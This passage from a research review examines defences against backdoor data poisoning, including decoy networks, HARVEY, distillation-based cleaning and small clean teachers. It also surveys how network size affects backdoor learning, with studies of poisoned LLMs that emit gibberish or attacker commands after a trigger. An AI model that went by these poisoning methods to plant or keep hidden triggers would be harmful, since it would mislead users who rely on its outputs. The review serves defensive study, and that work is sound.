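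The decoy also absorbed some benign knowledge, because the easiest clean images are quick to learn as well. If it keeps this knowledge, the main network never learns it, and the defender throws it away with the decoy. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the weights on the two predictions vary by sample. They measure each branch's uncertainty by its entropy $E$, which is zero when all the probability is on one class. The weight on the main network is

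$$w_{\text{main}} = \frac{E(P_{\text{main}})}{E(P_{\text{main}}) + E(P_{\text{decoy}})},$$

and the decoy gets the remainder. When the decoy is already certain about an easy picture of a dog, most of the weight goes to the main network, which then has to learn the picture too. Fixed weights gave a worse trade-off for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10:

| Weight on main network / decoy | Clean accuracy | ASR |
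|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 82.2% | 0% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 85.1% | 47.7% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| Set by entropy | 89.8% | 0% |

When the decoy and main networks had equal weight, the main network lost more than seven points of clean accuracy because some knowledge stayed in the decoy. Giving the main network more weight recovered most of that accuracy, but the main network then learned the backdoor.

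The flaw in the entropy rule is that it also sends poisoned samples to the main network, because the decoy is certain about them too. Additional losses prevent the main network from copying the decoy. One pushes the two branches' predictions apart, so if the decoy predicts "cat" for a patched dog, the main network has to predict something else. Others keep the branches' internal features apart, hold the decoy to what it learned in the previous epoch and steer the main network away from it.

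This task is easier than a teacher's. In one example that Zhu and colleagues examined, the main network confidently assigned a poisoned image to a class that was neither the target nor the true class. That is enough to block a backdoor, but LfD's teacher has to favour the true class.

### A model trained to recognise poison

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, go further and deliberately train a model to be as backdoored as possible. Their method, HARVEY, needs no trusted data. It uses this model to find the poisoned samples, then trains a separate, clean model on the rest.

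To sort the samples, HARVEY uses reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction in the usual loss. If $p_y$ is the probability the reference model gives to a sample's label and $C$ is a positive constant, this simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}} = C(1 - p_y).$$

This loss always lies between 0 and $C$, whereas ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit. HARVEY can therefore split the samples at $C/2$, where the model gives the label a probability of one half, so the defender does not have to adjust the threshold for an unknown attack.

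The method has four stages:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs and provisionally mark the half of the samples with the lowest loss as poisoned. If the poisoning rate is 10% and this half contains all the poison, its rate is 20%.
2. Start a new reference model and train it on the suspected poison. Then make it unlearn samples that look clean by raising its loss on those it classifies correctly. Split the full dataset again with this model and repeat, each time training on the half of the suspected poison with the lowest loss.
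3. Rescue clean images of the target class. By the last round the reference model is so biased that it marks most real cats as poisoned. The reference model from the first round still knows something about ordinary images, so HARVEY uses it to separate the real cats from the patched dogs.
4. Train the final model on all samples now marked as clean.

With WideResNet-16-1 on CIFAR-10, HARVEY found 99.69% of the poisoned samples on average across six attacks. About a third of the samples it discarded were clean, but the final model's clean accuracy still averaged 88.9%, compared with 89.6% for an undefended network. Its ASR was below 2% for every attack.

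Zhao and Wressnegger compared this with DBD and D-ST, two earlier methods that use the loss to collect clean samples instead. The table gives the average share of poison left in the data that each method marked as clean.

| Method | Poison left, WideResNet-16-1 | Poison left, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| DBD | 6.73% | 7.95% |
| D-ST | 7.05% | 1.69% |
| HARVEY | 0.04% | 0.03% |

HARVEY did equally well with the small network and the larger ResNet-18, but D-ST did much worse with the small one. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute D-ST's drop to the small network's failure to learn the benign task fully. If they are right, shrinking a network can impair its ability to learn the benign task without impairing its ability to learn the backdoor, which is the opposite of what LfD needs.

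However, DBD did slightly better with the small network, so the pattern isn't consistent. The paper's claim that a strongly backdoored reference model separates samples more reliably than *any* benign one also goes beyond its evidence. Zhao and Wressnegger tested only two alternatives, and these differ from HARVEY in more than the kind of model.

### Whether this applies to LfD's teacher

A supporter of small teachers can reply that most of these weak models are not small networks trained normally. DPoE's trigger-only model is part of a pretrained BERT, so it starts with general knowledge of language and an odd token stands out. Zhu and colleagues make the same criticism of defences designed for language models. They show that poisoned images lie in a fairly separate region of the feature space of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, but are mixed with clean images when the network trains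 from scratch. When they fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on poisoned data, the size of the decoy hardly mattered, and a single transformer block was enough to reduce the ASR from about 97% to 2.69%.

Training from scratch takes more intervention. Zhu and colleagues say that the decoy's early lead is temporary and that the main network eventually learns the backdoor too unless something prevents it. Without their additional losses, removing the decoy left an average attack success rate of 90.79% across five attacks. Their decoy also includes an attention layer meant to focus on the trigger. HARVEY's reference model departs even further from normal training because it repeatedly learns from heavily poisoned data and unlearns clean samples.

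Another difference is that a decoy is trained jointly with a larger network that can classify the dogs, so it can reduce the shared loss by specialising in the white square. LfD's teacher is supposed to learn the real task itself, and most of its training samples are clean.

These objections weaken the evidence from traps and decoys, but they don't show that a small network avoids learning the trigger. A trap usually fails because the large network has learned the trigger too, which doesn't make a small teacher any safer.

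One result gives the small teacher some support. Zhu and colleagues tried a decoy with one convolutional block instead of two. It still worked against the BadNets patch but failed against WaNet's warp and Dynamic, an attack whose trigger varies with the image. ASR was above 80% for both. The researchers explain that weaker decoys could not capture these complex triggers. A small enough teacher might miss them for the same reason, though it would probably still learn a white square. A larger decoy with three blocks also failed against both attacks. They found that it learned Dynamic's trigger quickly, but its predictions became so confident that the entropy rule sent the poisoned samples to the main network. How a decoy's size affects its success therefore depends partly on their weighting rule.

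The loss curves in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* are harder to dismiss because they come from a complete network, WideResNet-16-1, trained alone, from scratch and with the usual loss. Without a defence, its average ASR after training was 97.73% across ten attacks. The best reply is that this network may not be small enough to test LfD's idea. It reached 89.12% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10, so it evidently had the capacity to learn both the backdoor and most of the real task. LfD's argument concerns networks without the capacity for both, and Li and colleagues did not train anything smaller.

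## The case for a teacher backed by trusted data

The first two positions disagree about what a small network learns from poisoned data. The third is that a defender shouldn't have to guess which is right. Whether a teacher has learned the trigger depends on the trigger, the poisoning rate and the network, and the defender knows only the network. On this view, a teacher is reliable only if something outside the poisoned dataset makes it so, usually a small set of trusted data.

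### What the poisoned dataset cannot settle

Many defences treat poisoned samples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. A statistician who knows that genuine measurements follow a bell curve can judge a point too far out to be genuine. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out that nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so there is no agreed standard for calling a dog photo with an added patch abnormal.

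Its main example is a backdoor triggered by hats. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels, which were correct, unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The altered pictures were at least roughly plausible, and an unpoisoned dataset would look much the same if cat owners often photographed their cats in hats.

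Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

Every defence therefore depends on an assumption about the data or the attack. Some rely on poisoned samples forming a separate cluster in a network's internal features. Others rely on the trigger being small, or on poisoned samples never improving accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to design a trigger that violates it, and a plain white square may be enough to violate LfD's.

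*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin by which a model favours the given label on samples with feature $\phi$, after training on exactly $k$ other samples with that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

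A rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few extra pictures improve accuracy on that breed, while grass is a weak one. To estimate feature strength when 1% of CIFAR-10 images carried a red square as the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. They assume that no natural feature is stronger than the trigger, arguing that such a feature would make a better backdoor than the attacker's own.

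This argument shows that a defender has to bring in something the dataset doesn't contain, either an assumption or more data. It doesn't prove that the defender needs trusted data. The strongest-feature defence uses none, and neither do *Anti-Backdoor Learning* or HARVEY, which both assume that networks fit poisoned samples unusually easily. Trusted data is attractive because a defender can check where some photographs came from, but can't check how quickly a network will learn an unknown trigger. It won't remove natural backdoors, though, because the objects that act as triggers, such as tennis balls, also appear in clean ImageNet pictures.

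### Fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored network

*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) identifies Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), published in 2021, as the first defence to use distillation against backdoors. The defender copies a trained, backdoored network and fine-tunes the copy (trains it a little further) on a small set of clean, labelled images. The fine-tuned copy becomes the teacher and the original becomes the student, so the two are the same size.

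The student imitates the teacher's attention instead of its predictions. A convolutional layer turns an image into $C$ feature maps $F_1, \ldots, F_C$, which are grids that record where each filter responded. A common way to combine them into one heat map is

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2.$$

Training pulls the student's heat maps towards the teacher's on the clean images, while a cross-entropy loss keeps its answers correct.

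*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested NAD against six attacks with 2,500 labelled images. On CIFAR-10, NAD reduced the average ASR from 97.18% to 11.26% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 21.31%. Both methods did worse on GTSRB, where NAD left an ASR of 31.83% and fine-tuning left 54.87%.

Trusted data did not guarantee a clean teacher in these tests. Against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning left an ASR of 97.14%. NAD, which produces its teacher by the same kind of fine-tuning, left 52.74%. The trusted images don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't penalise a network for responding to it. The backdoor fades only if the weights that carry it happen to change while the network adjusts to the clean images.

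*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways to clean a teacher. An encoder is a network trained on unlabelled images to turn a picture into a list of features, which others then use to train classifiers. The study covered two attacks: BadEncoder, in which the attacker controls the encoder's training, and BASSL, in which the attacker only poisons its data. The defender had 5% of the clean pre-training data, or 2,500 CIFAR-10 images.

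The simplest teacher was a fine-tuned copy of the encoder. Fine-pruning deletes neurons according to how active they are, and ANP deletes those most sensitive to small disturbances. MOTH reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it. The table gives averages over three classification tasks, measured on the teachers before distillation.

| Teacher | Accuracy, BadEncoder | ASR, BadEncoder | Accuracy, BASSL | ASR, BASSL |
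|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored encoder, uncleaned | 75.9% | 99.2% | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.0% | 21.6% | 69.8% | 13.9% |
| Fine-pruned | 64.1% | 24.5% | 68.8% | 17.5% |
| ANP | 60.7% | 29.4% | 62.3% | 10.8% |
| MOTH | 59.6% | 34.4% | 61.1% | 32.6% |

(The paper prints 29.51% as the average ASR for fine-pruning against BadEncoder, but its three results average 24.5%.)

Han and colleagues rank the fine-tuned teacher first, using a score that weights accuracy and security equally. BASSL succeeded less often against ANP than against the fine-tuned teacher, but ANP's accuracy was more than seven points lower. The fine-tuned teacher was not fully clean, since it still assigned about a fifth of triggered images to the target class under BadEncoder.

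The student's starting weights also mattered. Against BadEncoder, a student that started as the backdoored encoder ended with an ASR of 27.5%, higher than its fine-tuned teacher's. A student that started from random weights and first trained briefly on the clean images ended at 15.3%. Against BASSL, the choice made little difference (9.3% and 8.9%). The abstract reports a drop from 80.87% to 27.51%, which is misleading because the first number averages both attacks and the second covers only BadEncoder.

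### Trusted images with a backdoored teacher

A defender can also leave the teacher backdoored, as Pang and colleagues do, and have the student imitate it only on trusted, clean images. The student then learns the real task but is never trained on the teacher's responses to the trigger. The images need no labels, because the only loss is the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions.

The student starts as a copy of the teacher with some of its weights replaced by random ones, from 1% in the first layers to 27% in the last convolutional blocks. Resetting early layers destroyed basic visual features without breaking the backdoor. Resetting deeper layers weakened the link between trigger and target label while preserving more of the model's ability to do the real task.

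With 2,500 unlabelled images, the average ASR fell to 3.74% on CIFAR-10 and 0.54% on GTSRB, and clean accuracy dropped by about one point on each. NAD, given 2,500 labelled images, did much worse on ASR but had higher clean accuracy on GTSRB.

The images don't have to show the right kinds of object, but it helps. Pang and colleagues also cleaned CIFAR-10 networks with pictures from other datasets:

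| Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 3.7% |
| 2,500 traffic signs (GTSRB) | 82.6% | 18.0% |
| 2,500 from Tiny-ImageNet | 91.1% | 15.3% |
| 20,000 from 1,000 ImageNet classes | 92.0% | 9.7% |

The student's random starting weights are probably essential. An exact copy of the teacher already makes the same predictions, so its distillation loss is zero from the start. *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoored text classifiers and starts the student as an exact copy. Ordinary distillation on clean text left an average attack success rate of 92.91% across six attacks.

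Their solution is to use the trusted data to find some of the poison. It has three steps:

1. Copy the backdoored model and fine-tune the copy on trusted texts with deliberately *wrong* labels. This ruins its ordinary predictions but leaves most of the backdoor intact.
2. Run both models on the suspect training set. On a clean text their predictions now differ widely, but on a poisoned text both still give the target label. Texts on which the two models barely differ are probably poisoned.
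3. Train the student to imitate the original model on the trusted texts and to move away from it on the suspected poison, alternating between the two.

With 320 trusted texts per class and 32 suspected poisoned ones, the method reduced the average ASR from 95.95% to 1.79% on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. Clean accuracy barely changed. The second step misses many poisoned texts for some triggers, but the method needs only a few dozen of them, so missing some would do less harm than wrongly flagging clean texts.

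NT-ML is closer to LfD's setting because the defender trains the networks on a poisoned dataset. Huo and Wolter noticed that a backdoored network often ranks the true class second. Given a dog image with the trigger patch, for example, the network predicts "cat" but usually ranks "dog" second. On triggered images from a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the true class was among the top two predictions more than 80% of the time.

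They therefore train a second network on the first one's soft predictions, after removing the labelled class and rescaling the rest. For the patched dog, this removes "cat" and leaves "dog" as the top prediction. This method needs no trusted data, but it isn't enough by itself, because the average ASR across six attacks fell only from 94.4% to 78.3%.

The two networks then teach each other on trusted images. The first network is more accurate, so the second learns from its predictions. The first, in turn, learns to match the internal feature maps of the second, which is less backdoored. Both also train on the correct labels. With trusted data equal to 5% of the training set, average ASR on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.3%, against 12.0% for NAD in the same tests. Clean accuracy fell by three points.

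Huo and Wolter also report the share of triggered images that the final network classifies correctly, which most studies leave out. It averaged 74%. This share is a better measure of a teacher than ASR alone, because a teacher has to favour the true class.

A student trained by one fixed teacher network inherited that teacher's weakness. The accurate teacher produced an accurate student with a high attack success rate (ASR), and the less backdoored teacher produced a safer but less accurate one.

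### A small clean teacher for a large language model

W2SDefense, the method in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, looks most like LfD because a small teacher guides a much larger student. However, the teacher is clean because the defender downloads an uncompromised small language model from its official source and trains it only on clean data, not because of its size.

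The threat also differs, because the defender has a clean dataset but a large language model whose weights already contain a backdoor. Retraining all the weights of a large model takes a lot of compute, so users often adapt it with a method such as LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices. The backdoor usually survives this adaptation.

The defender first trains all the weights of the small teacher, usually BERT, on the clean task data. The large student then trains on the same data with LoRA and three losses:

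$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}.$$

The student is trained with three losses, which are cross-entropy on the correct labels, a loss for matching the teacher's soft predictions, and the squared distance between the final internal features of teacher and student. The teacher, BERT, has shorter feature vectors than the student, so it gets an extra layer that converts them to the student's length.

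The researchers tested the losses separately on three large models, with a fixed sentence as the trigger. The table shows the ASR on SST-2.

| Losses used | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and soft predictions | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and feature alignment | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Feature alignment produced most of the effect. Soft predictions, which are the usual way to train a student from a teacher, contributed little, although Qwen2.5 needed them as well. This is probably because the training set contains no triggers and a backdoored model already answers clean sentences correctly, so it barely has to change to match the teacher's answers. To match the teacher's features, however, the large model has to reorganise how it represents any sentence.

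This is not strong evidence against soft predictions in LfD, because the teacher and the labels almost never conflict in W2SDefense. LfD's student trains on the patched dog images themselves, where a clean teacher's prediction of "dog" contradicts the label.

The experiments also can't show whether a small teacher is better than a large one. GPT-2 worked as well as BERT in a test with a rare-word trigger, and W2SDefense kept the ASR below 10% for Qwen2.5 students from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. But the researchers did not try a large clean teacher, or a small one trained on poisoned data. They chose a small teacher because it takes little compute to train in full. Results were also weaker on a news-topic dataset with more classes, where one ASR remained at 46.8%.

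Wu and colleagues report an average ASR of 27.25% for W2SDefense on SST-2, compared with 1.79% for their own method. But their backdoored model was BERT, so this comparison did not test a small teacher with a much larger student.

### A clean teacher is not always enough

*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can learn a backdoor from poisoned distillation data even with a clean teacher, which the previous sections treated as the goal.

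A clean teacher normally corrects the false label on a dog image with a trigger patch, but an attacker can manipulate the image so that the teacher also misclassifies it as the target class. The label and the teacher's soft prediction then agree on the wrong class, so both terms of the loss train the student to associate the trigger with that class. The teacher never learns this association, so testing the teacher for a backdoor would find nothing.

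They report high attack success rates with little loss of clean accuracy. The attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 10%, measured as a share of one class rather than of the whole dataset.

This is a problem for any defence in which the student learns from the teacher on untrusted images, including LfD. Ignoring the labels and following only the teacher would not solve it, because the teacher misclassifies these images. However, the attack assumes that the attacker can see how the teacher classifies the manipulated images. Training the teacher privately makes this attack harder, but it is unclear how much harder.

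Inspecting the teacher can also miss a dormant backdoor. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (NeurIPS 2025) describes teachers that pass backdoor tests but produce backdoored students, even when the distillation data are clean. This risk matters most to a defender who downloads the teacher or builds it from downloaded weights. It threatens W2SDefense if the small language model is less trustworthy than assumed. A defender who trains a teacher from random weights avoids this risk.

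### How much trusted data, and who has it

The methods differ more in what they ask of the defender than their similar ASRs suggest.

| Method | Teacher | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|
| NAD, as Pang and colleagues tested it | Fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network | 2,500 labelled images |
| Pang and colleagues | The backdoored network itself | 2,500 unlabelled images |
| W2SDefense | Small language model trained on clean data | A clean training set for the task, plus a clean small model |
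| NT-ML | Network trained on the poisoned data, then corrected | Labelled data equal to 1–10% of the training set |
| BeDKD | The backdoored model itself | 80–640 labelled texts per class |

One person could label 5% of CIFAR-10's training set, or 2,500 images, in about seven hours at ten seconds an image. For the full ImageNet collection, with over 1.2 million training images, 5% would be more than 60,000.

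Finding a trustworthy source of images is often harder than labelling them. A defender can't draw a sample from the suspect dataset, because at a poisoning rate of 10%, a random 2,500 images would include about 250 poisoned ones, and even at 0.5% about 12. Someone checking by eye would notice a white square on a dog labelled "cat", but could easily miss a slight warp in the image. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images also have correct labels, so there is no labelling error to find.

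The trusted data therefore have to come from somewhere the attacker couldn't reach, such as photographs the defender took. A company that buys outside data to extend its own collection probably has enough. A team that scrapes its whole dataset from the web may have none, and LfD would help that team most if small teachers do stay clean.

W2SDefense makes the most demanding assumption, that the defender has a complete clean training set. If LfD's defender had one, they would not need a teacher, because they could train the large network on it directly. W2SDefense makes sense only because its large model is already backdoored when the defender receives it.

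Smaller amounts of trusted data can be enough, though clean accuracy may fall. With trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, Huo and Wolter found that several rival defences failed against at least one attack, with ASRs around 80%, while NT-ML had the best worst-case result. With only 80 texts per class, BeDKD kept the ASR below 2% for all six attacks on SST-2, but clean accuracy fell to about 85% for two of them.

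For text, a defender may be able to generate the trusted data. Wu and colleagues cleaned offensive-tweet classifiers using text written by GPT-4o instead of real tweets. The average ASR fell from 96.3% to 1.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.4%. Clean posts from a separate hate-speech dataset worked slightly better, with an ASR of 1.0% and a clean accuracy of 81.7%.

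## How network size changes what is learned from poisoned data

A defender with no trusted data still faces the original dispute over whether a small network trained on poisoned data misses the trigger or learns it and little else. The direct test is to train one network at several sizes on the same poisoned data. A few research groups have run similar experiments, mainly to find out which models are easiest to attack. In nearly all of them, the smaller model learned the backdoor less well, which favours LfD. However, most of the classifiers they tested had already learned something useful for the real task before being trained on poisoned data, unlike a teacher trained from scratch.

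### Classifiers of different sizes

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, varied the size of two small architectures trained by federated learning, in which many devices each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attacker controls some of the devices and gives false labels to rare natural inputs, without adding a trigger such as a white square. Examples include positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled "negative" and photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck".

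For the tweets, they used an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and set the length of both its word vectors and its internal state to 25, 50, 100 or 200 numbers. The vocabulary had 135,071 words, so the word vectors alone take about 27 million parameters at the largest size and 3.4 million at the smallest. The backdoor was easy to insert at sizes 100 and 200 and became harder to insert below that. For the planes, they used VGG-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. A version with wider layers learned the backdoor more easily than the standard one, and a thinner version learned it less easily. The researchers plot these results but don't give success rates in the text. They warn that the smaller models were also worse at the main task.

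The small models would probably have learned to recognise a white square more easily than a Southwest plane. To recognise the plane, a network has to learn the airline's colours on an aircraft seen from many angles, and the attacker had only 196 training photographs, plus rotated copies. Updates from the honest devices also kept moving the shared model back towards clean behaviour, so the attacker's influence depended on how often its devices took part, and there is no poisoning rate comparable to the usual 10%. In the standard set-up, the models were already about 78% accurate on the planes task and about 75% accurate on the tweets when training began.

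Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report figures for two network sizes in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which has roughly twice as many parameters, on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image.

| Poisoning rate | Epochs | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 |
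|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 98.9% |

The results at 5% poison are the best evidence for a small teacher in any of these studies. Using ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-50 lowered the ASR by about 30 points and clean accuracy by less than two. At 15% poison, most of that advantage was gone, and tripling the poison raised ResNet-18's ASR by more than switching to ResNet-50 did.

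Two features of the experiment helped the smaller network, though. Both networks came pretrained, and standard pretraining for these models uses ImageNet, which contains all ten Imagenette classes, so they could recognise the objects before they saw any poisoned images. The attack also had no single target label. It moved each class to the next one in the list, so class 3 with the trigger became class 4. (ASR here means the share of triggered images that moved as intended.) To do this, a network must detect the trigger, recognise the true class and then shift the answer, which takes more capacity than learning that a white square means "cat".

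Cinà and colleagues also studied simpler classifiers with convex losses, for which training reaches the best possible loss regardless of what it learned along the way. This removes the order of learning from the problem and leaves only the limit on complexity. They minimised

$$L(D, w) + \beta\, L(P, w) + \lambda\, \Omega(w),$$

where $D$ is the clean data, $P$ the poisoned samples, $w$ the weights and $\Omega$ a penalty on large weights. At $\beta = 0$ the classifier ignores the poison and at $\beta = 1$ it counts in full. The faster the loss on triggered test images falls as $\beta$ rises from zero, the more readily the classifier takes up the backdoor.

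Heavily penalised classifiers generally learned the backdoor slowly. On two-class tasks such as aeroplanes against frogs, with 10% poison, some settings gave high clean accuracy and an ineffective backdoor, as LfD's teacher requires. Larger or more visible triggers left fewer such settings. For linear classifiers, however, the paper reports these settings where the penalty is weak, which is hard to reconcile with its general conclusion. The penalty limits the size of the weights, not their number, so this result supports using a large teacher with a strong penalty at least as much as it supports using a small teacher.

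Abad and colleagues conclude that large models are more vulnerable, but they compared four architectures rather than one architecture at several sizes. All four were pretrained, and most of their layers stayed frozen. At poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%, VGG-19 was usually the easiest to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. AlexNet was also the least accurate, with 84.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 2% rate, compared with 92.8% for VGG-19.

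Size explains that ranking poorly. GoogLeNet has roughly a tenth of AlexNet's parameters and was still easier to backdoor. AlexNet's ASR was close to zero when only its last layer was trained, but the backdoor began to work when the researchers trained all three fully connected layers, even though the network's total number of weights was the same. Abad and colleagues doubt that capacity is the full explanation. They suspect AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, but say that this needs more experiments.

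### Language models

Most recent work on size and poisoning concerns language models, and its results are mixed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that size had almost no effect. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

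The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times more clean text. The models also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training. Larger models might learn the trigger more easily, but they normally get more data, so greater dilution could have hidden the effect. To check this, the researchers also trained the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well.

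Other studies found that larger models are easier to backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three sizes of one architecture on the same 100 billion tokens (word fragments), with 0.1% poison. They then trained each model further on clean data and counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the attacker's command.

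| Parameters | ASR, trigger that occurs in ordinary text | ASR, rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Poisoning barely affected ordinary ability. Before the clean training, the poisoned models' average benchmark score was within one point of an unpoisoned model's at every size.

*Subliminal Corruption* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier work by Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily and that the behaviour was harder to remove from them. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports a smaller effect of size in models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the average ASR over three attacks was 94.2% for a model with 14 billion parameters and still 78.6% for one 28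 times smaller, with 0.5 billion.

The disagreement may come from what each group measured. Souly and colleagues tested for a simple response during and at the end of poisoned training. Hu and colleagues tested for a specific command after several stages of clean training, and they suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through those stages. If so, size affects how well a model keeps a backdoor more than whether it learns one. The Verilog results only partly fit this explanation, because size had some effect there even without a later clean stage.

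Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned samples matters much more than their share of the data. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) shows a limit to this. Its fine-tuning sets were small, and doubling the clean examples from 100 to 200 eliminated the backdoor when every update used the whole dataset. The backdoor partly survived when updates used small batches, as is normal, possibly because small batches give the network more updates. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, because they needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them.

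These models were all too small to memorise their training data, which is the most relevant point for a defender training an image classifier. A model with 600 million parameters read 12 billion tokens once, far too many for it to memorise, yet it learned a trigger from 250 documents. Being too small to fit the whole training set therefore does not protect a model by itself, at least when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is simple.

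The effect of size is harder to transfer to small image classifiers. Even the smallest of these language models has thousands of times more parameters than WideResNet-16-1, the network whose loss on poisoned samples fell quickly in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. The slope between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters is no evidence of what happens between 20,000 and 200,000. Clean training data also contradicts the backdoor more often in image classification. Thousands of correctly labelled dogs contradict the label "cat" on a patched dog, while hardly anything in ordinary text contradicts the rule that a strange phrase precedes gibberish. And a classifier trains on the same poisoned images in every epoch, so 50 poisoned images over 100 epochs give it 5,000 exposures.

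### Four variables in one dispute

The argument over small teachers mixes together what a network can represent, the order in which it learns, how long it trains, and how complex and frequent the trigger is. Considering these factors separately suggests that each side is right in some conditions. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which tests it as a whole.

A network can learn a backdoor trigger only if it can represent it. Nearly any convolutional network can represent a white square, but a slight warp of the whole image or an airline's colours requires more capacity. Shrinking a network should therefore prevent it from learning complex triggers well before simple ones. The results for the thin VGG-9 are consistent with this, as are those for Zhu and colleagues' smallest decoy, which learned the patch but not WaNet's warp. Memorization capacity is also part of this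 limit.

Within that limit, the order of learning determines which rule gets the available capacity. When training starts from random weights, learning the square reduces the loss sooner than learning to recognise the dog, so a small network may use up its capacity on the square and the easiest real features. A pretrained network can already recognise the dog, so only the remaining capacity is available for the trigger. This would explain why ResNet-18 resisted a 5% attack fairly well while the much smaller WideResNet-16-1, trained from scratch, learned most triggers within two epochs. The attacks also differed, however, so order isn't the only possible explanation. Abad and colleagues also conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when training from scratch, although their evidence comes from unfreezing AlexNet's layers, not from training whole networks from scratch.

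The effect of training time depends on whether the network learns the clean task or the trigger first. ResNet-18's ASR at 5% poison rose from 42% to 53% between 10 and 50 epochs, while its clean accuracy gained less than two points, so stopping early would have made it a safer teacher with little loss of accuracy. If the network learns the trigger first, stopping early has the opposite effect.

The trigger may matter more than network size. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) analyses a trigger that adds the same shift to every poisoned input. In the paper's theory, the three factors that determine the trigger's success are the share of poisoned data, the direction and size of the shift, and the distribution of the clean data; network size is not among them. The best direction for the attacker is the one in which clean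 data thin out fastest, and if the clean data occupy only a flat slice of the input space, an arbitrarily small shift can be enough. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised ResNet-152's ASR from 40% to over 90% at a 1% poisoning rate, a bigger difference than halving a network made in Cinà and colleagues' tests.

Put together, the four variables give the following expectations for a small teacher trained from random weights.

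| Trigger | Stopped early | Trained to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, many samples | Knows the trigger and little else | Knows the trigger and the easier real features |
| Simple, very few samples | Probably clean, but inaccurate | Uncertain; depends on how much the trigger reduces the loss |
| Complex, many samples | Mostly clean | Clean only if too small to represent the trigger |
| Complex, very few samples | Clean, but inaccurate | Clean |

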